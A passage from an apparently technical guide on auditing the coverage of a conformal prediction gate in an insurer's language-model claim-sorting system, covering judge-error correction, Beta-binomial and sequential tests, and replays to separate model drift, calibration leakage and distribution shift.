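For the insurer, this is (0.922 − 0.20)/(0.96 − 0.20) = 0.722/0.76, or 95 percent. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. This judge's two kinds of error cancel when true coverage is 83.3 percent. Its figure is too low above that point and too high below it. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to adjust the target instead of the measurement. With this judge, a gate that meets its target should have a measured coverage of 92.2 percent, which the insurer can compare with its own figure.

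### The price of the correction

The insurer has to estimate s and f from claims that people have labelled too, and this adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 claims and staff label a random 400 from the same traffic, finding 380 covered claims and 20 misses. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected figure as

[m(1 − m)/N + c² × s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − c)² × f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)²,

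where N is the number of claims the judge labelled, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of covered claims and misses in the staff's sample. If the insurer treated s and f as exactly known, its 95 percent interval would be 95 percent plus or minus 0.7 points. With their uncertainty included, it is plus or minus 2.8 points. More machine labels shrink only the first term. The divisor also matters: a judge that barely separates covered claims from misses has an s − f near zero, and every error in the estimate grows accordingly.

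A margin of plus or minus 2.8 points is wider than the 2.1 points the insurer would get from its 400 staff labels alone. Prediction-powered inference uses the same data, but it starts from the judge's rate on the large set and adds the difference between the human rate and the judge's rate on the small set. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use it to raise alarms about deployed models in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. For the insurer, the judge marks 92.2 percent of the 10,000 claims as covered. On the 400 claims, it marks 369 as covered and staff mark 380, a difference of 2.75 points. The estimate is 92.2 + 2.75, or just under 95 percent.

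The result is unbiased however poor the judge is, because the judge's average error is the same in both sets and cancels. The small set must be a random draw from the same claims for this to hold. A more general version gives the judge a weight λ:

coverage = staff's rate on the small set + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the small set).

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The interval here is narrowest when λ is about 0.5.

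| Method | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 92.2% ± 0.5 |
| 400 staff labels alone | 95% ± 2.1 |
| Correction formula | 95% ± 2.8 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 95% ± 2.2 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.5 | 95% ± 1.7 |

The uncorrected judge gives the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true value. With the right weight, the 400 staff labels are as informative as about 630. A team with few labels may not get this benefit because it has to estimate the weight from those same labels, which Choi and colleagues list as a source of considerable uncertainty.

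The correction formula has an advantage over the prediction-powered estimate when coverage has changed since the human labels were collected. Suppose true coverage falls to 88 percent, the judge's error rates stay the same, and the insurer reuses last quarter's 400 labels. The judge now marks 86.9 percent of claims as covered, and the formula corrects this to 88 percent. The prediction-powered estimate is 89.6 percent with λ = 1. With λ = 0.5 it is 92.3 percent, which misses more than half of the fall. Lee and colleagues show the same effect in simulations.

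However, the judge's error rates may change with the model it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one judge graded two models' answers to the same biology questions, and s − f was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. In that study, applying one model's error rates to both could reverse which appeared more accurate. An insurer that changes its sorting model should therefore measure the judge's error rates again. With either method, fresh human labels from current claims are the safer choice.

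### How good judges are

Judges differ in the direction of their errors as well as the number. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback on faulty student programs. Most recognised over 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy looked high only because little of the feedback was invalid. A judge that passes 96 percent of covered claims and 75 percent of misses would measure true coverage of 95 percent as about 95 percent and true coverage of 85 percent as 92.9 percent, shrinking a 10-point gap to about 2 points.

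The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which graded answers to legal questions, was too strict. It agreed with people in 88.3 percent of cases, but it rejected 15 percent of the correct answers and passed only 3 percent of the wrong ones. With those error rates, a gate with a true coverage of 95 percent would have a measured coverage of 81 percent. A team therefore needs both error rates, because agreement with people is a poor guide to whether a judge can measure coverage.

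Stronger models have not removed the problem. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues compared the number of human labels needed to correct a judge with the number needed to measure accuracy directly. They tested 56 pairings of a judge with a model on each of two benchmarks. Using the judge saved human labels in 6 pairings on the text benchmark and in none on the benchmark with images. On the latter, GPT-5.5 as a judge passed 84 percent of right answers but also 40 percent of wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84 percent of GPT-5.5's text answers correctly, yet correcting for its errors would take four times as many human labels as measuring accuracy directly. The comparison favours the judges because it leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to calibrate them. It covers only the correction formula, so a prediction-powered estimate might still have saved labels.

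High coverage raises the accuracy a judge needs before the formula beats human labels alone. At 95 percent coverage, Lee and colleagues' condition requires a judge that is equally accurate on covered claims and misses to be right about 96 percent of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers, met the condition there. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

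Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of judges in panels built from a single Qwen3 model, and of 0.66 to 0.71 in panels built from MiniMax models. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19 percent of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item when at least four judges called it invalid raised this to 31 percent, but the resulting estimate of the share of valid feedback was still off by up to 2.8 percentage points. A regression that estimated each judge's error rates from a small set of human labels reduced that maximum error to 1.2 points.

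## Decide whether the gap is larger than chance

Suppose the insurer has rechecked its labels and sampling, every claim had the same chance of being audited, and the count is still 274 covered claims out of 300. A faultless gate can produce that count through bad luck in the draw of the 500 calibration claims, the 300 audited claims, or both.

### Luck in the calibration claims

The insurer's threshold is the 476th smallest of its 500 calibration scores. To see how much the true coverage of such a threshold varies, pick any share t and mark the point below which a share t of the population's right-category scores lie. True coverage is at most t exactly when the threshold is at or below that point, which happens when at least 476 of the 500 calibration scores are. If the calibration claims are independent draws, each score falls below the point with probability t, so

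P(true coverage ≤ t) = P(at least 476 successes in 500 trials with success probability t).

Seen as a function of t, the right-hand side is the distribution function of a Beta distribution with parameters 476 and 25. For n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α, let a = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and b = n + 1 − a. Then

true coverage ~ Beta(a, b), with mean a/(n + 1) and standard deviation √(ab / ((n + 1)²(n + 2))).

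Angelopoulos and Bates credit this result to Vladimir Vovk. It does not depend on the model or the subject matter. It assumes that no two scores are equal, but Hulsman (2022) proves in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* that ties can only raise coverage relative to this distribution.

Across calibration draws, the insurer's true coverage has a mean of 95.0 percent and a standard deviation of 1.0 point, and about 2.8 percent of draws would leave it below 93 percent. A large shortfall is much more likely with a small calibration set. In *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) give the example of a gate with 30 calibration cases and a 90 percent target. Its true coverage has about a 15 percent chance of being below 85 percent and about a 4 percent chance of being below 80 percent.

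More calibration data reduces this variation, but slowly. According to *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023), a team needs 1,806 calibration cases to keep true coverage within one point of 95 percent in 95 percent of draws. Keeping it within half a point takes 7,278 cases.

### Luck in the audit

If the gate's true coverage were known, the number of covered claims in the audit would follow a binomial distribution. But true coverage is itself a draw from the Beta distribution, and a binomial count whose success probability is Beta-distributed follows a Beta-binomial distribution. For an audit of m cases,

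P(k of m covered) = C(m, k) × B(k + a, m − k + b) / B(a, b),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from m, and B is the beta function. For the insurer, m = 300, a = 476 and b = 25.

Marques proves the law by adding one claim at a time, assuming only exchangeability. The first audited claim is covered with probability 476/501. If it is covered, its score joins those at or below the threshold, and the next claim is covered with probability 477/502. If it is not covered, the next probability is 476/502. The outcomes are not independent, because every audited claim is compared with the same threshold, so each outcome gives a little information about how good that threshold is.

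The standard deviation of the measured rate, which Angelopoulos and Bates give in a more general form, is

√(ab(n + m + 1) / (m(n + 1)²(n + 2))).

For the insurer it is 1.6 points. A larger audit would bring it down towards 1.0 point but not below, because auditing more claims doesn't reduce the chance variation from the original 500.

### How unusual 274 out of 300 is

The measured 91.3 percent is 2.3 standard deviations below the mean. Summing the Beta-binomial probabilities for 274 or fewer covered claims gives 2.2 percent, so about one sound gate in 45 would do this badly. (If the insurer would have been equally concerned by a figure this far above target, it should roughly double that probability.)

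Shuffling the claims gives the same number. Of the insurer's 800 claims, 24 in the calibration set and 26 in the audit scored above 0.88. If nothing distinguishes the two groups, these 50 highest scores should include about 19 audited claims on average. Randomly shuffling the 800 claims puts 26 or more audited claims among the top 50 in 2.2 percent of cases.

Many teams would run a plain binomial test instead, which takes true coverage to be exactly 95 percent and gives a probability of 0.5 percent. The difference between the two results depends on the size of the calibration set:

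| Calibration claims | Law of true coverage | Standard deviation of true coverage | Standard deviation of measured rate, 300 audited | Chance of 274 or fewer covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Beta(96, 5) | 2.1 points | 2.5 points | 8.9% |
| 500 | Beta(476, 25) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | Beta(951, 50) | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.3% |
| 5,000 | Beta(4751, 250) | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.6% |
| Plain binomial test | fixed at 95% | 0 | 1.3 | 0.5% |

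With 100 calibration claims, the insurer's result would be unremarkable. With 5,000, the two tests nearly agree.

The binomial test checks whether the threshold in use covers at least 95 percent of current claims, however it was chosen. The Beta-binomial test checks the whole procedure, that is, whether a correct calibration on claims like today's could have led to this audit result. A correctly calibrated gate can fail the binomial test because some correct calibrations produce thresholds with coverage below target. This happens more often as the audit gets larger. If the insurer audited 10,000 claims, a binomial test with a 2.5 percent false-alarm rate would reject about three in ten correctly calibrated gates. The Beta-binomial result is therefore the one to use when deciding whether to look for a fault.

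For the insurer, a 2.2 percent probability justifies some quick checks but would be weak grounds for replacing the model. Bad luck in the calibration draw alone would lower true coverage to 91.3 percent less than once in 1,000 times. Bad luck in the audit alone would make a gate with exactly 95 percent coverage look this bad about 5 times in 1,000. The combined figure is higher, at 22 in 1,000, because moderate bad luck in both is more likely than extreme bad luck in either.

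Whatever the cause, the insurer also needs to know how low coverage may be. The two-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson bound gives an exact 95 percent interval for true coverage, here 87.6 to 94.3 percent. If true coverage were 87.6 percent, 274 or more covered claims would occur with a probability of only 2.5 percent, and if it were 94.3 percent, 274 or fewer would occur with the same probability. The shortfall is therefore probably between 0.7 and 7.4 points.

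Even if chance alone produced the audit result, the threshold is probably somewhat low. After 274 covered claims and 26 misses, Marques's sequence gives a probability of (476 + 274)/(501 + 300), or 93.6 percent, that the next claim is covered, which is below the nominal 95 percent. Setting the threshold with a safety margin would have made a low threshold less likely, but it would also have made the prediction sets longer.

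### A gap too large for chance

Some gaps are so large that little calculation is needed to distinguish them from chance. One commercial service takes a share-price chart, finds 200 similar historical patterns and publishes a range for the return over the following days. The range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it should contain the actual return 80 percent of the time. In *From Retrieval to Calibrated Retrieval*, a post promoting the service, grahammccain gives the operator's own account of an audit of 400 held-out cases, which found coverage of 68.2 percent for five-day returns and 64.2 percent for ten-day returns.

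The operator took these ranges from the historical returns without conformal calibration, so the Beta law does not apply and audit noise is the only chance variation to consider. At 80 percent coverage and 400 independent cases, its standard deviation is 2.0 points. The five-day figure is almost six standard deviations low, which would happen by chance less than once in a million audits. Share prices move together, so the cases were probably not independent. But even if they held only as much information as 100 independent cases, the gap would be nearly three standard deviations.

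The operator then fitted a conformal correction on 400 cases and tested it on another 400. Coverage was 82.5 and 80.5 percent for the 80 percent ranges, and 48.5 and 53.5 percent for the 50 percent ranges. These figures miss their targets by up to 3.5 points, much like the insurer's, yet all four are within one standard deviation of what the Beta-binomial law predicts. For these sample sizes, the standard deviation is 2.8 points at an 80 percent target and 3.5 points at a 50 percent target.

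### Looking until a bad figure appears

The insurer's 2.2 percent applies only to a single audit, planned in advance and checked once. Suppose the insurer audits a fresh sample every week and investigates whenever the gate fails a test with a 2.5 percent false-alarm rate. For a gate exactly on target, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.975⁵², or 73 percent. If the team reports only the week that prompted the investigation, ordinary noise will look like strong evidence.

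Adding each week's labels to a running total does not solve this. Pace and Salvan (2020), in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, simulated streams of yes-or-no outcomes and recomputed an ordinary 95 percent interval after every observation from the 100th to the 4,000th. In 41 to 43 percent of the streams, the interval excluded the true rate at some point. In about 12 percent, two intervals from the same stream did not overlap, so a team could have announced one conclusion and later contradicted it.

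If the number of looks is small and fixed in advance, the insurer can divide the permitted error among them. With four planned looks, each interval needs 98.75 percent confidence, which leaves 0.625 percent in each tail. The binomial probability for 274 of 300 is 0.5 percent, which is below that limit, so the result would still count as evidence that this threshold covers less than 95 percent. It would no longer count as evidence of a fault in the procedure, because the Beta-binomial probability is 2.2 percent.

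A confidence sequence is the appropriate tool for a dashboard that people can check at any time. An ordinary interval has its stated confidence only at one sample size chosen beforehand. As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains, a confidence sequence contains the true value at all sample sizes simultaneously with the stated probability, so the insurer can look as often as it likes and stop when it likes.

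Herbert Robbins developed such sequences in the 1960s. In the simplest version for a coverage rate, after m audited claims of which k were covered, the 95 percent interval consists of every coverage value c for which

C(m, k) × cᵏ × (1 − c)ᵐ⁻ᵏ ≥ 0.05 / (m + 1).

The left-hand side is the probability of the observed count if true coverage is c. The 1/(m + 1) on the right is the average of that probability over all values of c from 0 to 1, weighted equally. The interval excludes a value of c once this average is more than 20 times the probability under c.

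This holds at every look because testing a value of c is like betting against it. A gambler starts with €1 and bets at odds that would be fair if c were the true coverage. The gambler's wealth at any time is the average probability divided by the probability under c. In a fair game, the chance that €1 ever grows to €20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The true coverage therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of ever being dropped.

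With 274 of 300 claims covered, the interval runs from 84.5 to 95.9 percent, which includes the 95 percent target. It is 11.4 points wide, 1.7 times the width of the exact interval for a single look at the data. A gambler betting against 95 percent coverage would have only €1.37 by now. If coverage continued at the same rate, the insurer would need about 560 audited claims before the interval excluded 95 percent.

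Part of the extra width comes from giving equal weight to implausible coverage levels, such as 20 percent. Pace and Salvan note that the guarantee holds for any positive weighting chosen before the data arrive. With a Beta(19, 1) weighting, which has a mean of 95 percent, the insurer's interval narrows to 85.4–95.5 percent. A team concerned only about low coverage could also use a one-sided boundary, which *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) provides.

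Robbins's formula as given here assumes that coverage stays the same throughout. Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, uses margins that also allow it to change from case to case, in which case the interval is for the average true coverage so far. One of them, in its two-sided 95 percent form, is

margin = (1/m) × √(2(m/4 + ρ) × ln(20√((m/4 + ρ)/ρ) + 1)),

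where ρ is a positive constant fixed in advance. With ρ = 10 and 300 claims, the margin is 8.8 points on either side, so average coverage could be anywhere from 82.6 to 100 percent. The margin is this wide partly because it uses the largest variance that a yes-or-no outcome can have, which occurs at 50 percent coverage. At 95 percent coverage the actual variance is less than a fifth of that.

### Searching through subgroups

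Suppose the audit contains 25 claims from each of the insurer's twelve categories, and true coverage is exactly 95 percent in all of them. Each category has a 3.4 percent chance of four or more misses, which would put its measured coverage at 84 percent or less. The chance that at least one of the twelve categories has that many misses is 34 percent. Someone who looks at the category with the lowest measured coverage will therefore often find what looks like a serious fault but arose by chance.

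Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a common summary, the lowest coverage across groups, as a check on whether a gate works equally well for everyone. This check is sensible, but the lowest of twelve noisy figures will usually be below 95 percent even if every group is on target. That lowest figure should be compared with the lowest expected by chance, not with the target.

The Bonferroni correction divides a 5 percent false-alarm rate by twelve, so each category is tested at 0.42 percent. A category then needs at least six misses in 25 claims, or coverage of 76 percent or less, to count as a finding. This makes real problems hard to detect, because a category with a true coverage of 85 percent would have six or more misses in only about one audit in six. When a category looks bad but has too few misses to count under the corrected test, the insurer can draw a new sample from that category alone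 and test it once, without the correction. The new test must exclude the claims that drew attention to the category.

### Misses that come in clusters

The calculation for 274 of 300 assumes the claims are independent, but one hailstorm can produce dozens of nearly identical claims, and the model may make mistakes on a particular broker's form every time. If the model gets one claim from such a group wrong, it will probably get the others wrong too.

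Clusters in the calibration set make true coverage more variable. Ramos and colleagues analyse the extreme in which all cases in a cluster have the same score. If the insurer's 500 calibration claims formed 100 such clusters of five, the threshold would be the 96th smallest of 100 distinct scores, and true coverage would follow Beta(96, 5), the same distribution as for 100 calibration claims in the table above. This clustering would raise the chance that 274 or fewer audited claims are covered from 2.2 to 8.9 percent, assuming the audited claims are independent.

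Clustering in the audit increases the binomial part of the noise. If claims come in groups of g, and outcomes within a group have pairwise correlation r, the variance of the measured rate around true coverage is multiplied by 1 + (g − 1)r. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so 300 audited claims are equivalent to only 100 independent ones. The standard deviation of the measured rate rises from 1.6 to 2.4 points, so 91.3 percent is only about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean.

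If the insurer drew its 300 claims at random from a much larger number filed in one month, the exact interval is still valid for the gate's coverage that month, even if storms caused some of the claims. It is too narrow for the gate's coverage in other months, which may have no storm or a different one.

To check whether clustering matters, the insurer can list its 26 misses by storm, broker and form. If they come from many unrelated sources, the 2.2 percent is probably about right. If ten of them share one broker's form, the effective sample is smaller than 300, and the insurer should estimate the noise by repeatedly resampling whole groups of claims instead of single claims. That estimate will still be rough if there are only a few large groups, and adding claims from other brokers and months will improve it more than adding claims from the same ones.

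## Replay the calibration cases through the live system

The audit result justifies some quick checks. The quickest is to send the insurer's 500 calibration claims through the live system and compare each claim's new score with its old one. This needs no new labels because the insurer already knows the claims' correct categories. The claims haven't changed, so a systematic difference in scores must come from the system.

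The claims should enter where customers' claims enter, as original documents and not as saved prompts, with payments and letters switched off. A saved prompt would bypass any change to the prompt template or to the documents the system looks up. The threshold stays at 0.88. Suppose the replay gives these counts:

| | Covered now | Missed now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered at calibration | 446 | 30 | 476 |
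| Missed at calibration | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 458 | 42 | 500 |

Coverage on these claims has fallen from 95.2 to 91.6 percent. The 446 claims covered both times appear in both figures and cancel, which leaves

coverage lost = share pushed out − share pulled in = 30/500 − 12/500 = 3.6 points.

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, show that this identity holds whichever way the scores move.

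The audit measured 91.3 percent on current claims, so the drop from the calibration figure splits into two parts:

95.2 − 91.3 = (95.2 − 91.6) + (91.6 − 91.3) = 3.6 + 0.3 points.

The first part compares two systems on the same claims, and the second compares old and new claims on the same system. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) use the same split in *Continual Calibration* to separate model drift from data drift. The changed system accounts for almost all of the insurer's gap. But the second part, 0.3 points, has a margin of about 4 points either way, so the claims may have changed too.

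### A paired test

If the system had not changed, a claim that switched sides would be about as likely to move in as out. The 42 switches would then behave like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 has a probability of 0.8 percent. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. (The insurer fitted its threshold to the old scores, which tilts the test slightly against the new ones, but only by about one claim.)

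Treating the two results as separate samples of 500 would give a probability of 2.2 percent. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that pairing is more sensitive because both runs face the same questions, so much of the luck in which questions were drawn cancels out. The gain is largest when few cases switch. If 20 claims had moved out and 2 in, coverage would still have fallen by 3.6 points, but the probability would be about 1 in 8,000.

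### Variation between runs

A language model can give the same claim different probabilities on different runs, even at temperature zero, the setting that always picks the most likely next word. Computers round intermediate results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how this order can depend on which other customers' requests the server processes in the same batch.

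*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on four open models. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. The insurer's cut-off of 0.12 is in the sensitive range, so a claim whose right category gets a probability of about 0.12 may be covered in one run and missed in another.

Run-to-run variation moves as many claims out as in, on average, so it adds switches without favouring either direction, and the paired test allows for it. The insurer can measure this variation by replaying the claims twice through the live system. If 5 claims move out and 4 move in between the first run and the second, run-to-run variation explains only a small part of the original 42 switches.

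The coin-toss calculation fails if all scores in one run shift together, for example because that run used different hardware. The insurer should therefore repeat the replay at several times of day, and rerun the old version too if it is still available. It should count coverage separately for each run. Averaging a claim's scores before applying the threshold would measure the coverage of a different gate from the one the insurer operates.

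A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give an inexpensive way to notice this:

1. Send the same one-letter prompt repeatedly in two periods, and record the log probabilities of the possible first words of the reply.
2. Average each word's log probability within each period, and take the mean absolute difference between the periods.
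3. Shuffle the responses between the two periods many times and recompute the difference each time.
4. Suspect a change if few shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one.

In tests on modified open models, this method could detect a single step of further training. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 model endpoints hourly for more than four months, using the same distance with a stricter alarm rule, and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them, though one said it makes changes regularly. An alarm does not show whether coverage has changed, but it is a good reason to run a replay. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI returns a system fingerprint to help users track such changes. The insurer can store this fingerprint with every score.

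### What changes a score when the claim stays the same

A new model version is the most obvious possible cause. Shihab and colleagues trained five open models on one task after another while keeping the original thresholds. Across seven sequences of classification tasks, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4. In the most pronounced case, coverage fell from 92 to 61 percent while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Most of the coverage loss came from the outdated thresholds, since rescoring 200 held-out cases per task with the new model and recomputing the thresholds reduced the average loss to 1.5 points.

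Accuracy is a poor warning sign of coverage loss because it depends only on the model's first choice, while coverage depends on the right answer's probability even when that answer comes second or third. In one of these experiments, changes in accuracy explained 18 percent of the variation in coverage loss, compared with 89 percent for changes in the distribution of scores. Some of the contrasts between accuracy and coverage are exaggerated because accuracy was already low. On one language-inference task, coverage fell from 87 to 34 percent with almost no change in accuracy, but the model had been right only 30 percent of the time on a three-way choice, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

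An update that raises a model's average accuracy can still make it worse on particular cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines five updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems analysed, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. Not every such reversal would be a miss in the insurer's gate, because the prediction set may still include the correct category after it drops from first to second place.

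Changing the temperature can change coverage without changing accuracy. Suppose the model gives a claim's right category 0.20 and a wrong one 0.80, and the gate computes its scores after applying the temperature. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so the right category gets 0.04/(0.04 + 0.64), or about 0.06. The model's first choice is still wrong, but the right category is now below the 0.12 cutoff, so the set contains only the wrong category and the system acts on it.

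Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small open models at four temperatures and three levels of numerical precision, which providers lower to save memory. They fixed the live system at low precision and a temperature of 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, coverage was 90.2 percent when calibration used the same settings, against a 90 percent target. It averaged 63.9 percent when calibration used the other eleven combinations. On a topic-classification benchmark, the averages for individual models ranged from 79.5 to 94.6 percent, so mismatched settings did not always reduce coverage.

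A new prompt can shift every score, even if it only adds a category. The categories' probabilities sum to one, so a thirteenth category leaves less for the other twelve. *Coverage Hides Churn* (2026) reports five tests on image classifiers with the old calibration left in place. Coverage of the old classes moved by at most one point, but at least one decision about an old label changed on 60 to 67 percent of images. The insurer should compare whole prediction sets in the replay, not only the coverage figure.

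In systems that look up documents, replacing the search component can also change the answers. *RAGFlip* (2026) examined 143 questions for which a new search component retrieved worse passages than the old one. With the old passages, the model had answered 119 questions wrongly and 24 correctly. With the new passages, all 24 correct answers became wrong.

A trivial change can break the answer parser, which matches the model's output to the category names. If a new version writes "water-damage" with a hyphen, a strict parser may give water damage a probability of zero. A cluster of scores at exactly 1 in the replay is a sign of this. One of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected altered the output text but not the probabilities.

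The context can also include other agents' answers. Hu and Su found that coverage fell from 90 to about 74 percent when models that had been calibrated alone were shown unanimous wrong answers from other agents.

If several parts changed at once, the insurer can replay the claims with one new part at a time. Suppose 472 claims stay covered with only the new prompt, 463 with only the new model, and 458 with both. The separate losses are 4 and 13 claims, but the joint loss is 18 because some scores cross the threshold only when both parts change. The new model causes more of the loss, though restoring the old prompt would also help a little.

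### Faults present from the start

If 475 of the 500 claims are covered in the replay, the system has probably not changed, but the threshold may have been wrong from the start. You can't detect this from the old calibration figure, because the counting rule guarantees that 476 of the 500 claims are covered, however misleading their scores are.

One possible fault is a threshold that is too low because the model trained on some of the calibration claims. Suppose it saw L of them, and all L now score below the threshold. The 24 claims above the threshold then all come from the remaining 500 − L. The threshold is the (476 − L)th smallest score among these clean claims, so by the same counting argument as before

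expected coverage = (476 − L)/(501 − L).

| Calibration claims seen in training | Expected coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% |
| 100 | 93.8% |
| 214 | 91.3% |
| 300 | 87.6% |
| 400 | 75.2% |

With 214 leaked claims, this fault alone would produce the insurer's audit figure. The calculation is a worst case, since a model rarely memorises all of its training data.

Tuning the scores on the calibration set is a milder version of the same fault. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, measured how much further coverage was from a 90 percent target when image classifiers used the same images for tuning and calibration instead of separate ones:

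| What was tuned | 100 classes, 2,500 calibration images | 1,000 classes, 5,000 calibration images |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 0.14 points | 0.04 points |
| Two numbers per class | 1.13 | 6.63 |
| The model's last layer | 5.5 | 21.3 |

Tuning on the calibration cases loses more coverage when there are more adjustable values, and less when there are more cases. An insurer that tuned a single temperature on its 500 claims probably lost little coverage, but one that retrained part of the model on them could have lost several percentage points.

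A team can also overfit without adjusting any values, by trying many gates on the calibration set and keeping the one with the shortest prediction sets. Some gates have short sets because their thresholds are low by chance, and choosing the shortest favours them. If the thresholds of 20 equally good gates varied independently, the chosen gate's coverage would average about 93 percent instead of 95, and with 100 gates about 92 percent. Real gates are calibrated on the same claims and often make similar mistakes, so the loss is usually smaller.

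In *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024) used the same 500 calibration cases to choose among 400 candidate models for predicting a property of proteins and to calibrate the chosen model. Coverage was 88.1 percent against a 90 percent target. When they used half of the cases to choose and the other half to calibrate, coverage was 90.2 percent and the intervals were about 6 percent wider. Coverage fell further short when the calibration set was small. In one simulation with 200 candidates, it was 81.1 percent with 50 cases and 89.8 percent with 600.

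Zeng and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average loss from choosing among M candidates with n calibration cases:

loss ≤ √(ln(2M)/(2n)) + 1/√(2n × ln(2M)).

For 400 candidates and 500 cases, the limit is 9.4 points. That is about five times the loss in the protein experiment, so the limit is too loose to estimate the actual loss. Selection alone would have brought the insurer to 91.3 percent only if it had chosen among roughly a thousand gates whose chance errors were independent, so a team that compared a handful of prompts should look for another cause.

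Choosing a gate separately for each claim is riskier. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, warn that picking the smallest of several valid prediction sets can invalidate the coverage guarantee. For example, if two gates with 95 percent coverage miss different claims, and the set that misses is always the smaller one, picking the smaller set reduces coverage to 90 percent.

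### Fresh claims from the same months

All three faults show up on claims that played no part in training, tuning or selection. The insurer can draw 500 such claims at random from the months that supplied the calibration set, label them, and send them through the live system. If the threshold is sound and the system has not changed, coverage on these claims should be 95.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points by the audit formula. Coverage of 91.3 percent would be 2.7 standard deviations below that.

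The insurer should use claims from the same months, because recent claims could differ for reasons unrelated to the calibration. It should also remove near-copies, such as a claim that both a customer and a broker submitted, since the model may have seen the other copy.

| Replayed calibration claims | Fresh claims from the same months | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 95% | About 95% | The claims have changed since then, or the audit figure is off |
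| About 91% | About 91% | The system has changed |
| About 95% | About 91% | The calibration claims influenced the model, its tuning or the choice of gate |

More than one fault may be present, and differences of a point or two are within the noise.

### What a clean replay does not exclude

The last row of the table also covers a fault that can arise after calibration. If the insurer retrains its model on closed claims, the new version may have been trained on all 500 calibration claims. Its scores on them will look excellent even if its coverage of new claims has fallen. The same happens if the system looks up past cases and finds the calibration claims with their final categories attached. The insurer should keep these claims out of both the training data and the past cases the system can look up.

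A replay can also miss a small change. If 6 claims move out and 5 move in, the estimated loss is 0.2 points with a margin of about 1.3 points either way, so the real loss could be one point even though the replay shows no clear loss.

A replay can also miss temporary faults. A faulty prompt that was live for two weeks and then withdrawn will lower the audit figure for that period but will not affect a later replay. Chauvin and colleagues mention that providers might switch to lighter models at peak times, which a replay at night would not detect. Logged model versions and fingerprints can show whether the replay ran on the same system as the audited claims.

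Finally, the replay tests the system only on the kinds of claims the insurer had at calibration. If customers have since begun to file claims by phone photo, or a new type of policy has brought in unfamiliar cases, coverage can fall on the new claims even if all 500 old claims keep their scores.

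## Look for a change in the cases

If coverage is about 95 percent both in the replay and on fresh claims from the same months, the most likely remaining cause is a change in the claims themselves. Whether the insurer can find the change without more labels depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change, but the same input would still have the same right category. For example, customers begin to file claims by phone photo.
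- **Label shift:** some right categories become more or less frequent, but the claims within each category look as they did before. For example, a bad winter triples the number of storm claims.
- **Conditional shift**, often called concept drift: the same input now has a different right category. For example, the insurer rewrites its rules so that a pipe that bursts in a frost counts as storm damage.

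| What changed | A test that can find it | A test that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Distance of new inputs from the calibration inputs | Counts of predicted categories, if the new claims fall into the categories in the old proportions |
| Frequency of right categories | Counts of predicted categories | The model's confidence, or each claim's distance from old claims |
| Relation between input and right category | Fresh labels | Any test that uses only inputs and model output |

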